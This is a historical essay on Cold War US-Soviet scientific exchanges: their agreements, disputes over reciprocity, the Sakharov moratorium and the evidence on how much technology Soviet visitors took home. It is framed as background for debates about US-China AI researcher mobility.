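# What Cold War scientific exchanges suggest about US-China researcher mobility on AI safety

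## How the exchanges worked and what the comparison asks

From 1958 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's universities and laboratories under written agreements. The programmes were small and closely supervised, and they never stopped entirely, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They left a long record of what happens when a country lets in researchers from its main rival, which is relevant to a current debate about artificial intelligence (AI). American and Chinese AI researchers have long studied and worked in each other's countries, and new restrictions now hinder some of that movement.

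Does hosting a rival's researchers spread safety practices and trust, or capabilities? Supporters hope it will spread safety norms, meaning shared expectations about how a dangerous technology should be built, tested, guarded or limited. Opponents fear capability leakage, in which visitors go home knowing how to make their own country's weapons or AI systems more powerful. One visit can do both, so much depends on who came, how long they stayed and what their hosts let them see.

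### The channels

The oldest channel grew out of the Geneva conferences of 1955, where the Western powers proposed a broad programme of contacts and the Soviet side preferred to deal with each country separately. After a pause following the Hungarian revolt of 1956, William Lacy of the State Department and the Soviet ambassador, Georgi Zarubin, negotiated the agreement that the two governments signed on 27 January 1958. It covered culture, education and science, and the governments renewed it every two years until 1973, when they moved to longer terms. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower* (1958), the Soviets first offered to exchange five students a year, and the Americans persuaded them to accept twenty in the first year and forty in the second.

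The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts that, at Soviet request, the 1958 agreement also allowed the two countries' academies of sciences to set up their own programme. The academies signed an agreement for it on 9 July 1959. Each would send about twenty prominent scientists over two years to lecture and look at research, at least half of them academy members. Others would come for a month to study work in a named field, or for up to a year to do research. The sending academy had to give three months' notice of each visitor's interests and the institutions he hoped to see. It paid the visitor's fare and salary, and the host paid for lodging, medical care and laboratory materials.

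Appendices to the agreement, which the National Research Council reprints, list what each side wanted to study. The Soviet academy asked to send two people to study automatic control, one to study gas dynamics and the behaviour of materials under stress, and one to spend six months on information theory. The Americans asked to study radioastronomy, probability, celestial mechanics and the conditioned reflexes of primates. Both lists included the biochemistry of cancer, organ transplantation and the control of influenza. Leaving out the lecturers, each side requested about fifty person-months of visits over the two years.

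By the mid-1970s this interacademy exchange had grown to 167 person-months a year in each direction. On average, about fourteen Soviet scientists were in the United States at any time, and about fourteen Americans were in the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s the exchange fell to about 50 person-months a year in each direction, or about four visitors at a time. The National Research Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the programme, and not to any finding about lost secrets.

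Graduate students and young faculty had a separate exchange. A group of American universities, the Inter-University Committee, ran it until 1969, when the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), founded in 1968, took over. Byrnes (1976), in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, counted about 650 Americans who spent an academic year in the Soviet Union through this exchange, mostly at the state universities of Moscow and Leningrad. Including language teachers and senior scholars, the total was somewhat more than a thousand over seventeen years, and about as many Soviet scholars came to the United States. More than 150,000 foreigners studied in the United States in 1974-75, and in most years Iceland sent more students than the Soviet Union did.

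Some American universities tried to arrange exchanges directly with Soviet universities instead of going through the central system. Columbia paired with Moscow, Harvard with Leningrad and Indiana with Tashkent, but they gave up within three years. Byrnes thought the underlying problem was that Soviet universities had no authority to agree to anything. A ministry in Moscow decided for them and sometimes did not pass on their letters.

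The last channel opened at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Between then and 1974 the two governments signed eleven agreements on joint research, covering science and technology, environmental protection, space, medicine and public health, agriculture, transport, the oceans, atomic energy, energy research, housing and the artificial heart. Earlier agreements had mostly paid for scientists to visit and get acquainted. Under the new ones, joint working groups were to choose problems and solve them together, with a federal agency in charge of each agreement on the American side. *A Progress Report on United States-Soviet Union Cooperative Programs* (1975), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the first meeting of the group on computers in management, in October 1972. Four Americans and six Soviets spent about a week choosing topics, and the Soviet members toured a telephone research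 centre, an insurance company and a service centre of the computer maker Control Data. Collaborative research started more slowly, and by Byrnes's count only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under the science and technology agreement three years after the summit.

### What each government wanted

American leaders spoke publicly of understanding, as when Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union*, hoped for "a better understanding" between the two peoples. Their confidential aims went further. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (1956), which grew out of a draft by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, treated exchanges as a way to change Soviet society from within. The hope was that visitors would see free debate, secure legal rights and full shops, and go home wanting the same. Eisenhower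 was thinking along these lines when he asked Dulles about a larger student exchange, "in the interest of accelerating the awakening of Russia".

Dulles told the National Security Council in June 1956 that the Soviets wanted to collect useful technical information and to set precedents that would open the doors of weaker countries. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) shows that he expected to lose something in some exchanges but gain overall. This is an adversary's reading of Soviet motives, but the Soviet choice of visitors fits the first aim. All twenty-nine Soviet participants in the main university programme in 1969-70 were scientists, whereas about four in five of the Americans who went to the Soviet Union over the years were specialists in Russian history, literature or politics. American officials knew what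 the Soviets wanted and used it as leverage, often withholding approval of technical visits until the Soviets gave way on exhibitions and other cultural projects. This bargaining led to decades of complaints about unequal access.

The agreements of the 1970s had a different rationale. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy with President Nixon, made scientific cooperation central to détente, the easing of tension between the two powers. Nixon told Congress that "habits of cooperation" would give both countries a growing stake in good relations. GAO auditors found little technical benefit to the United States in the first eighteen months. They warned that the flow of know-how might favour the Soviet Union, but acknowledged that political considerations might justify the concession.

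Spreading safe practice was not among these aims. In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the economist Carl Kaysen listed many purposes for the exchanges, from training young scientists to promoting trade, but the closest it came to safety was the word "disarmament" in a line about global problems. When safety norms did spread between the two countries, it was probably as a by-product or through people who had set out to spread them. A programme built for AI safety would have a different purpose, so the modest safety results of the general exchanges are weak evidence of how well it would work.

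### What a visit can carry

Scientists publish much of what they know, and a rival can read it without sending anyone. The arguments for and against a visit both rest on what publications leave out. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

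The clearest example is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which physicists find by setting a crystal vibrating and timing how long the vibration takes to die away. A group at Moscow State University had measured very high values, and Western laboratories tried for about two decades before one matched them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Part of the skill was hanging the crystal so that the support absorbed almost no energy, and the Russians used, among other things, a silk thread greased with pig fat. No written description was enough. Success came after a Glasgow group visited Moscow, a member of the Moscow team worked in Glasgow, and the two groups learned to trust each other. The case dates from after the Cold War and the know-how went from east to west, but it comes close to an experiment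 because the published results were available all along and only the personal contact was new.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge too. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they suggested, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted it back would have to redo much of the work. If they are right, a rival with all the documents may still lack knowledge that only a colleague can supply. A long stay in a laboratory is therefore more worrying than a shelf of reports, but it is also a better way to teach careful practice, which is also hard to write down. Short visits should pass on less of both kinds of knowledge, and many of those that the academies planned in 1959 were to last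 a month.

It helps to keep apart four things that a visitor may bring or take away:

- published science, which the visit only delivers sooner or explains better;
- unpublished know-how, including the tacit kind, which is where capability leakage mostly lies;
- safety practice, such as how a laboratory tests a device or guards against accidents and theft;
- information about the other side's intentions, such as what its scientists fear and what its government might accept in a treaty.

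These kinds of information overlap. Advice on making a weapon safer can reveal how the weapon works, and a host who explains a safety test may have to explain what is being tested. Unlike the other kinds, information about intentions can be useful even when neither side learns any science, and governments on both sides sought it.

### The questions and the records

To compare the cases, we can ask the same four questions of each: what travelled, who controlled it, what policy changed, and what would probably have happened without the visit.

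Answering the first question requires knowing the laboratory and the length of stay, because the field alone is a poor guide. Control was usually shared. The academies and universities nominated people, but both governments could refuse a visa or strike a laboratory from an itinerary, and in the Soviet Union the state owned the institutes themselves. The rules also sometimes lagged behind the programmes. The CIA's *Informal History*, written in about 1974, describes the intelligence agencies' part in the exchanges. It reports that two and a half years of argument preceded the 1958 agreement, whereas discussion of safeguards for the 1970s agreements began after they were signed.

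The hardest of the four questions is what would have happened without the exchanges, and for most visits the best available answer is an estimate of what was likely. In his study of the university programme, Byrnes noticed that the numbers of people exchanged followed political events with a lag of about two years, and he concluded that the exchanges had mostly reflected the state of relations and had not caused it. So even when a test ban followed a good year for visits, the visits may not have contributed to it. The National Research Council, by contrast, holds that scientific cooperation "undoubtedly contributed" to the eventual unravelling of the Soviet Union, because Soviet scientists saw Western openness and Western computers for themselves. That may be so, but they could also learn about the West from broadcasts, trade and tourists, and the Council does not try to separate these influences.

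The surviving records have biases. Academy reports give the fullest account of what scientists did and what they thought of it, but an academy reviewing its own programme has a reason to find it worthwhile. Kaysen's panel also relied on a survey of more than 100 American participants, all of whom had chosen to go. More than 25 evaluations from the 1970s and early 1980s, some by government departments and Congress, reached broadly similar conclusions, which lends those conclusions some support, but all of these evaluations were American.

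Intelligence files are biased the other way. The agencies' Committee on Exchanges (COMEX) was responsible for limiting technological loss, so its officials looked for losses. But they were also responsible for collecting intelligence from American travellers, which gave them a reason to want the visits to continue. The files now public have been censored. The memoranda in Carey (1958), in *East-West Exchange Program*, show the State Department and the Justice Department each trying to make the other responsible for watching Soviet visitors, but several of the missing passages appear to cover what the CIA had offered to do.

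University correspondence and participants' reports record daily frictions that official histories play down, though they come mainly from people who studied Russia and seldom from physicists. Memoirs describe motives and private conversations that are not in the files, but they were usually written decades later by authors with reputations to protect. Byrnes belongs partly in both groups. He worked with the Inter-University Committee from 1956 to 1969, had access to its files, and names his own experience as his main source. There is also a Soviet-side record. *Soviet-American Cultural Relations in the Late 1950's — Early 1960's* (Yudin, 2023) uses archival material to trace how the State Committee for Cultural Relations and other Soviet bodies managed the contacts. But most sources available in English are American, and they tend to describe Soviet purposes as Americans guessed them to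 be.

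## The dispute over reciprocity, 1958 to 1985

The exchange agreements were based on reciprocity, the demand that each side accept a comparable number of visitors from the other, in comparable fields, and give them similar access and freedom to travel. The two governments exchanged roughly equal numbers of visitors. The exchange was unequal in most other respects, and Americans argued for a quarter of a century over whether to tolerate that.

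### Equal numbers, unequal visits

*Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* gives figures for graduate students and young faculty that show how different the two groups were. The figures cover 1958 to 1969, except for the shares in science, which cover the exchange up to 1975.

| | Americans in the Soviet Union | Soviets in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share in science or technology | about 10% | about 80% |
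| Average age | 26 | 34 |
| Where they worked | all but 11 in Moscow or Leningrad | 62 institutions in 34 cities |
| Nominees the host government refused | 55 of 390 | 47 of 457 |

The contrast in placements makes the Soviets look somewhat more obstructive than they were. Moscow and Leningrad had the most important libraries and archives, and all fifty American nominees for 1961-62 asked to go to one of those two cities. But Americans who wanted to study in Irkutsk or Alma-Ata could not. The Inter-University Committee, which ran the American side, asked for five years before its representatives could even visit the university near Novosibirsk.

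An oversight in 1958 limited American access to Soviet laboratories. The Americans had agreed to deal with the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education, which ran the universities, but most Soviet academic research took place in institutes of the Academy of Sciences, where the Ministry had little influence. As a result, young Americans seldom worked where most Soviet research was done, while Soviet visitors worked where Americans did most of theirs. The Ministry accepted 52 Americans for 1975-76 and placed one in an Academy institute.

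Historians had similar trouble with archives. In 1958-59, one of the six Americans who asked for archival material got it, late in the year. Six of ten succeeded in 1960-61, and none did in 1961-62. Travel was no easier. One participant spent more than forty hours getting permission for a research trip from Moscow to Leningrad, even though the Ministry had approved the trip when it accepted him.

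The two governments refused nominees at fairly similar rates, about 14% of the Americans and 10% of the Soviets. American universities also failed to place another 39 Soviet nominees, mostly because they had nobody to supervise projects such as building railway engines. The State Department generally refused people in fields close to national security, where an American might also have needed a clearance. The Soviet side refused people who wanted to study politics, recent history or the economy. It rejected five of the twelve Americans who proposed to work on the Soviet economy, while the Committee found places for all 26 Soviet economists with similar interests. The Ministry told an American who wanted to study land rent on collective farms to read Khrushchev's speeches instead. These figures understate the Soviet restrictions, because no American applied to study subjects such as the purges,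 which they knew would be refused.

Most of the young scholars the Soviet Union sent were scientists and engineers, but the American public may not have understood this. In a Harris poll of December 1963, which Byrnes cites, 69% approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34% favoured exchanging scientists and engineers.

### Bargaining over access

The State Department had held back technical visits to get American exhibitions into Soviet cities, and it used individual visas similarly. After the Soviet government let an atomic energy agreement lapse, it tried to send a nuclear specialist through the university exchange, and the Department turned him down. The Department also refused a metallurgist while the Soviets were stalling on a promised exchange of metallurgy delegations. According to Byrnes, the Soviet government never protested, presumably because it understood the reasons.

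Soviet retaliation often had little to do with the exchange itself. In the summer of 1960, after shooting down an American U-2 spy plane, the Soviets expelled two American exchange participants, three British and one French. The Ministry delayed the autumn placements, and the Soviet Academy postponed visits by Americans. Seymour Slive, a Harvard professor who arrived in Leningrad at about that time, never set foot in the university. In 1971 the Ministry cancelled its exchange with the University of Toronto because the university would not dismiss a Soviet defector.

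The Inter-University Committee tried making its acceptance of Soviet scholars depend on the Ministry's acceptance of Americans, with mixed results. In 1961 the Ministry rejected an American nuclear physicist and then nominated two Soviet ones. The Committee offered to take them if the Ministry would accept an American the following year, got no reply, and refused both. A year later the Ministry placed every American nominee. But when the Committee blocked three Soviet scholars in 1963 because the Ministry had rejected three Americans, the Ministry did not give in, and all six lost their year abroad. The two sides swapped specialists in mathematical economics in 1965, but the Ministry refused a similar swap in 1969.

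IREX, which took over from the Committee, won two small victories in 1975. The Ministry had announced that American married couples would pay an extra thirty roubles a month for their rooms. IREX said it would deduct the cost from its spending on Soviet visitors, and the Ministry backed down. IREX also suspended a programme for senior scholars after the Soviet Academy rejected two Americans, and the Academy then accepted them.

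Some of this may have been due to good relations between the governments rather than to firmness. Relations were good in 1962 and in the mid-1970s, when the Ministry accepted every young American, and Byrnes himself thought that the exchange mostly followed politics. The dispute over rent is better evidence that firmness worked, because IREX threatened to do exactly what the Ministry had done and could carry out the threat without hurting anyone's research.

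American universities would not go much further. In 1962 they declined to back a proposal to bar scholars who came from any Academy institute that was closed to young Americans. They never considered stopping Soviet visitors from studying recent American history. Byrnes thought that copying Soviet restrictions would betray American values and, in the long run, harm the United States more than the Soviet Union.

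### Who learned from whom

According to the National Research Council, Carl Kaysen's panel concluded in 1977, from a survey of American participants in the interacademy exchange, that American scientists had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. The panel expected the balance to become more even. It still found substantial scientific benefits for the United States, but gave more weight to things that are harder to measure, such as keeping up with Soviet science and enlarging the international scientific community. It was not very worried about the transfer of sensitive technology, because the programme concentrated on basic research. The Academy was judging its own programme, so its admission that Americans had taught more than they learned is easier to trust than its favourable findings about the programme's benefits.

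Results were more uneven under the science and technology agreement, one of those that grew out of the 1972 summit. As its first five years ran out, President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Academy to assess its benefits and advise on renewal, which led to the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation in the Fields of Science* (1977). *Cooperation in Science and Technology* (Ailes and Pardee, 1986), a longer evaluation, compared the activities, participants, funding and publications of the eleven working groups. In his review of the book, *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, William Carey wrote that a few groups started fast and achieved respectable results, several had little to show, and some late starters ran out of time when the agreement ended.

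Americans had something to learn in chemical catalysis, the use of substances that speed up reactions. The CIA's *Opinion Request* (1973) contains a July 1973 letter from the American side praising "the high quality of Soviet science" in the programme. A later progress report in the CIA's files describes the administration as working well but complains of an imbalance, with too few Soviets coming to the United States. In one project only a single Soviet fellow had worked in an American laboratory, and a Soviet principal investigator, Mark Vol'pin, had not yet visited. The imbalance does not show who learned more, because an American working in a Moscow laboratory brings his know-how with him. Washington cut back cooperation under the agreement in early 1980 and let it expire in 1982.

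According to the National Research Council, the evaluators behind 25 or more American reviews generally agreed that the most successful projects had specific aims and brought together people of roughly equal expertise. Soviet theoretical physics and mathematics were strong enough to make cooperation well worthwhile. In 1985 the White House science office also rated Soviet laser physics and fluid dynamics as comparable to American work, but put the Soviet Union behind in computer science and molecular biology. The evaluators complained that funding rose and fell with political relations, and thought that cultural benefits, though real, should not be the only reason for a scientific programme.

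Later workshops seem to support the idea that well-matched teams do better science, but the evidence is weak. The National Research Council reports that, of ten workshops the academies held between 1987 and 1989, those on string theory, condensed matter theory, lasers and earthquake prediction got the highest marks. One on vaccines, where the two sides had very different orientations, got the lowest. However, the organisers did the marking, and the balance between the two teams was one of their criteria.

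### The Sakharov moratorium

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident, and his treatment twice tested American leverage. In September 1973, when he seemed to be in serious danger, the National Academy's president, Philip Handler, warned the Soviet Academy that depriving Sakharov of his rights would end scientific cooperation. The Soviet government continued to tolerate him, and Byrnes credits the warning. He may be right, though foreign correspondents were also publicising the dissidents' cases and the Soviet Union badly wanted Western technology.

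In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled Sakharov to the city of Gorky. On 31 January Congress held a hearing, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). Congressman George Brown presented a resolution for a one-year halt to official and nonessential visits by Soviet scientists. He wanted to let Americans decide by conscience whether to travel, and to give Moscow a way to back down without humiliation. The Association for Computing Machinery and a group of 2,400 scientists had already gone further, suspending contact with Soviet colleagues over earlier imprisonments.

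The council of the National Academy voted ten to three to suspend joint symposia, workshops and new initiatives for six months. It exempted individual visits, which it left to each scientist's conscience, and talks on arms control. The first meeting affected was one in Arizona on lasers and matter, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviets, according to *Nature*'s *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). In December 1980, two scientists from the Institute of Chemical Physics in Moscow met Harvard and MIT faculty during a one-month visit under the exchange, as The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

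Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had reason to think the Americans wanted to resume meetings. In a December 1980 paper, in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), the Soviet Academy told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the National Academy's foreign secretary saw security talks as one way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. The Party approved preliminary talks for January 1981, while Sakharov remained in Gorky.

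By 1985 the National Academy's council had concluded that its channels to the Soviet Academy had "atrophied", in the National Research Council's word, so much that it could not realistically hope for Soviet help in human rights cases. After considerable argument, the council decided to rebuild a broad programme while Sakharov was still in exile. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power by then, US-Soviet relations were improving, and the MacArthur Foundation had given the National Academy $3 million for work with Soviet and Chinese scientists.

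Press, by then the Academy's president, had wanted to resume exchanges since 1984. The academies signed a new agreement on 1 April 1986. William Sweet (1986), in *US and Soviet academies sign agreement*, found no direct evidence linking it to any understanding about human rights. But the agreement contained a clause on "the environment affecting cooperation", which the National Research Council reads as a reference to human rights.

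Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, nearly seven years after his exile and eight months after the agreement. The timing suggests that renewed contact was more effective than withdrawal, but it is weak evidence. According to a letter by Press, Sakharov told interviewers that he owed his release to the Western academies, though he may have had their protests in mind as much as their return. Gorbachev's reforms alone could also explain the release. The moratorium was also a mild form of withdrawal, since it stopped the workshops but let individual Soviet scientists keep coming. It is still reasonable to think that Handler's 1973 threat was more effective than the 1980 suspension. While the threat stood, the Soviet Academy had a growing programme to lose, and once the Americans had carried it out, they had less left to threaten.

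Contact brought only modest influence at first. The Soviet Academy began to answer questions about persecuted scientists, but it would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than a tenth of the names on American lists. In 1988 its president publicly acknowledged that many scientists had suffered inappropriate treatment.

### Strict reciprocity and the reply to it

Critics in the 1980s wanted tougher terms. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a bipartisan committee that would report to Congress and assess the risks of any new scientific exchange before it began. After the Soviet Union jailed the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff, Lasater's *Eight Steps for Fairer U.S.-Soviet People-to-People Exchanges* (1986) questioned whether any American was safe there.

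Byrnes had made a more careful case a decade earlier. He wanted the United States to share advanced technology only as the Soviet Union progressed towards free movement and equal access. His argument was partly moral. He argued that formal exchanges gave respectability to a government that imprisoned historians, and that Americans had stopped noticing restrictions that once bothered them. He also thought technology gave the United States bargaining power, because Soviet leaders wanted it more than anything else the exchanges offered. He disliked government control over scholarship but accepted that his policy would increase it in the United States.

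Byrnes also supplied much of the reply. The two countries were trading different things, so an imbalance in one kind of exchange did not show that the United States was losing overall. The number of American scholars who had studied in the Soviet Union grew from about a dozen in 1955 to a large group of specialists twenty years later, and they could not have learned as much at home. Byrnes also thought an open country had less to fear from visitors than a closed one. Soviet scientists who had been abroad or had read Western journals were among the sharpest critics of their government's controls on travel and information, and they worked in the fields the government most needed.

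The gain in expertise is well documented, but the political effect is much harder to establish because scientists who resented the controls may have done so before they travelled. Byrnes conceded that Russia had a long history of absorbing Western technology without changing its political system. If the hope of changing Soviet society was mistaken, the case for tolerating unequal access rests mainly on what Americans learned about the Soviet Union and on the fields where Soviet science was good.

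American policy moved towards choosing those fields. The academies' 1986 agreement kept a quota of 50 person-months a year in each direction but let the receiving academy invite people beyond it. When the two governments later discussed a new science agreement, American negotiators asked for basic research in areas where the Soviets were world-class, according to Stec's *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact*. The Soviet side at first wanted to return to the 1972 terms, with access to applied science.

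Choosing fields well still depended on knowing what the other side had. At a virology workshop in the late 1980s, the Americans were disappointed by the Soviet work they saw. According to the National Research Council, they learned a few years later that the Soviets had left out Biopreparat, a huge complex of biological institutes and factories that served the military. Some of those institutes had the research skills the workshop was about. Equal quotas would not have helped, because the Americans did not know which institutes to ask for.

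## How much technology Soviet visitors took home

The Pentagon made its strongest public case against the exchanges in January 1982, when the journal *Science* printed a letter by Frank Carlucci, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The journal's executive officer, William Carey, had objected to *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon brochure that treated the exchanges as a threat to American security. Carey thought open communication made American science stronger, and he pointed out that nobody wanted exchanges in security-related fields. Carlucci replied that Soviet visitors were getting into those fields anyway, and he named some of them. The CIA sent the whole letter to officials in a 1982 memorandum, *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security*.

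### The visitors Carlucci named

Carlucci's best case was Sergei Gubin, who studied fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it, at an American university in 1976-77. Gubin's professor consulted for the US Navy on these weapons, and Carlucci remarked that one had to admire how precisely the Soviets knew where to send their "students". Gubin ordered many documents on the subject from the National Technical Information Service, which sold unclassified government research, and then went home to his work on fuel-air weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986) identifies his host as the mechanical engineering department at the University of Michigan. He came from the Moscow Institute of Physical Engineering, which trained specialists for military research.

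Gubin seems to have already known the field well when he arrived. An S. A. Gubin, almost certainly the same man, co-wrote *Distribution of spherical shock waves in a two-phase fuel mixture* (Gel'fand, Gubin and Kogarko, 1973), which dealt with a closely related problem. *Detonation rate in mixture of fuel and gaseous oxidizing agent* (Gubin, Borisov and colleagues, 1978) was submitted in December 1976, at about the time of the Michigan visit. Both papers also appeared in English, so American weapon designers could read them. Gubin was also visible on campus, where the student newspaper, the Michigan Daily (1977), interviewed him about the study habits of Soviet students and described him as a chemical research physicist, aged 33.

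Still, Michigan was a good place to learn about these weapons. The Michigan Daily also described research there towards a new generation of them, in which the shock wave from the fuel explosion would whip up a layer of explosive dust. Carlucci did not say what Gubin learned that was not in the documents, or whether any Soviet weapon improved as a result. Gubin's expertise makes it harder to judge how much he learned, because an expert has less to learn from a visit than a novice but notices more.

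The other two cases are weaker. Kirill Rozhdestvensky, from the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute, visited Michigan's department of naval architecture in 1979 and 1980. American officials learned only months after he left that his research paper concerned the wing-in-ground-effect vehicle, an aircraft that can carry more by flying very close to the surface. They had evidently supervised him badly. But Soviet engineers had been trying to build such craft for years, and Carlucci did not claim that the visit helped them.

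Talis Bachman, a psychologist from Tartu University in Estonia, went to Vanderbilt University in 1980-81 to study how people interact with machines. American researchers thought the field applied directly to head-up displays, which let a pilot read flight data without looking down. Bachman attended several important conferences and saw demonstrations of work funded by the Defense Department. If this was a loss, the Americans who ran the demonstrations were partly responsible.

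Carlucci's most serious example may have been György Zimmer, a Hungarian physicist who often visited American laboratories and, according to Carlucci, passed on what he learned about magnetic bubble memory, a type of computer storage, to the Soviets. When this came to light, the American government barred Soviet-bloc scientists from two conferences in early 1980, one on bubble memory and the other on lasers and fusion. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, listed bubble memory among Soviet acquisitions and gave its use as memories for tactical missiles. If that technology came from Zimmer, a scientist's visits did contribute to a weapon. However, the white paper does not mention him, and Carlucci did not say whether the laboratories were academic or industrial.

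Carlucci also complained about whole programmes. Under the energy agreement, the Americans had handed over a large magnet and details of a system for generating electricity from hot, ionised gas, while the Soviets failed to supply promised data on energy resources. He wrote that the United States had gained virtually nothing from the exchange on chemical catalysis, although the American side had praised the Soviet science in 1973. These complaints were mostly about fairness, but a project on metals came closer to leakage. An American government scientist stopped an exchange on superplasticity and fracture mechanics because both had military uses, but the Soviets later got the same information through a new project on corrosion.

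### The Corson panel's evidence

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether open scientific communication was harming national security. Six members with the highest security clearances met intelligence officials in May and June. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of American technology for its military systems, but that there was a strong consensus that universities and open communication were "a very small part of this problem".

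A senior intelligence official had estimated that the Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70% of the militarily useful technology that the Soviet bloc got from the West. Other Soviet organisations obtained most of the rest through legal purchases and open publications. Direct exchanges of scientists and students supplied a very small percentage, and the subpanel agreed with him on that.

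The intelligence agencies gave a similar account while arguing for tighter controls. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) is a secret text from February that appears to be a draft of the white paper the government released in April. It attributes the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant acquisitions to clandestine collection and illegal trade. Soviet intelligence probably obtained plans for the American C-5A transport aircraft through industrial espionage. An agent in an American company's foreign subsidiary supplied nearly $25 million in embargoed equipment, and Soviet buyers legally bought machines for grinding the precision bearings used in missiles. None of the losses it describes in detail came through an academic visitor. But it also reports a defector's remark that his East European service seldom needed to recruit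 American scientists because they were so talkative.

The subpanel also looked at known abuses by visitors. Some had strayed from their agreed field of study, spent time they could not account for or tried to evade limits on their itinerary. In the worst cases, visitors had made intelligence "drops" or tried to examine secure containers. The members found these episodes disturbing, but saw little evidence that any had led to a significant loss that benefited an identifiable Soviet weapon. They also thought that some intelligence officers misunderstood research, because they regarded heavy use of the library as suspicious when most American academics did the same.

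The subpanel's caveats weaken its finding considerably. The agencies had concentrated on the larger channels and had not specifically studied open communication, apart from watching visitors from Communist countries. A substantial number of Soviet participants in the IREX university programme had intelligence tasks, and such people were much more common on scientific exchanges than among Soviet exchange visitors in general. Officials could seldom trace a known leak to a particular piece of military hardware. The subpanel also heard that the Soviet bloc was trying harder to acquire technology from universities.

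The estimate also counts acquisitions by who collected them for the 70% figure, but by how they were collected for the exchange figure. What a visiting scientist collected while working for the KGB, the Soviet security service, could be counted in either figure. The very small percentage for exchanges may therefore leave out some of the visitors who were most useful to Soviet intelligence.

### What the Soviet records added

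In 1981 a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell gave the West internal records of the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. These are better evidence than American detections because they record what Soviet officials thought they had obtained, whether or not the West had noticed. They became a major source for the Pentagon's 1985 white paper. In 1987 a National Academy panel under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, reviewed the intelligence again. Its report covers the losses in the chapter *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*.

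The white paper explains how the system worked. Weapon designers told their ministries what Western equipment and documents they needed. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, turned these requests into a list of requirements and had a fund of about half a billion roubles a year to pay for them. It then assigned each requirement to one or more collectors. The collectors included the KGB, the military intelligence service (the GRU) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the National Academy's partner in the interacademy exchange. The ministries assessed what they received, and the Commission compiled the results in an annual report.

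From 1976 to 1980 the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements around the world. Soviet officials judged 5 to 10% of these the most significant for military research. The white paper gives approximate shares for the late 1970s and early 1980s:

| Collector | Share of all satisfied requirements | Share of the most significant |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European intelligence services | 60 to 70% | 90% |
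| Ministry of Foreign Trade | 15% | 9% |
| Academy of Sciences and two state committees for science and foreign economic relations | 20% | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several collectors sometimes helped satisfy the same requirement. The last row is the closest the records come to a figure for scientific contacts, and it suggests that these contacts yielded a fair amount of material but little of the best. Five percent of the most significant requirements is roughly 9 to 18 over five years, and that includes all Western countries and business meetings as well as academic visits.

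Some of the material that the Academy and the two committees acquired was valuable, including information on making composite materials for missiles, acoustic data for submarine sonars, and designs for machines that checked the dimensions of weapon parts. But the white paper also lists the collectors of about thirty selected acquisitions, and it names the Academy for only two, an acoustic vibrator used in sonars and one of these measuring machines. It also names the two committees for both, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade for the measuring machine.

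The table probably understates what the Soviets learned from scientific contact, because their intelligence services also collected material openly. KGB and GRU officers gathered it at Western conferences on radar, optics and energy, and Soviet officials rated some of it among the most significant for their military projects. The three most useful conferences were on radar, integrated optics, and aerospace and electronic systems. The Allen panel had this problem in mind when it urged the intelligence agencies to distinguish more carefully between espionage, illegal trade and open acquisition.

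KGB officers also liked to pose as members of academic exchanges. Such cover was evidently not essential to successful collection, because the GRU seems to have used it less often yet probably satisfied two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important defence ministries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes the GRU's greater success to its scientific orientation, bolder methods and wider choice of cover jobs.

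The records show that the Soviets were interested in American universities. They named about 20 campuses as sources of technology in the late 1970s and more than 60 in the early 1980s. They mainly wanted applied technology and engineering. They sought work on strong, heat-resistant alloys from MIT, Michigan, Carnegie-Mellon and others, and research relevant to laser and particle-beam weapons from MIT, Denver and Princeton. MIT was one of the Pentagon's hundred largest contractors, and the Soviets named it more often than most of the companies on that list.

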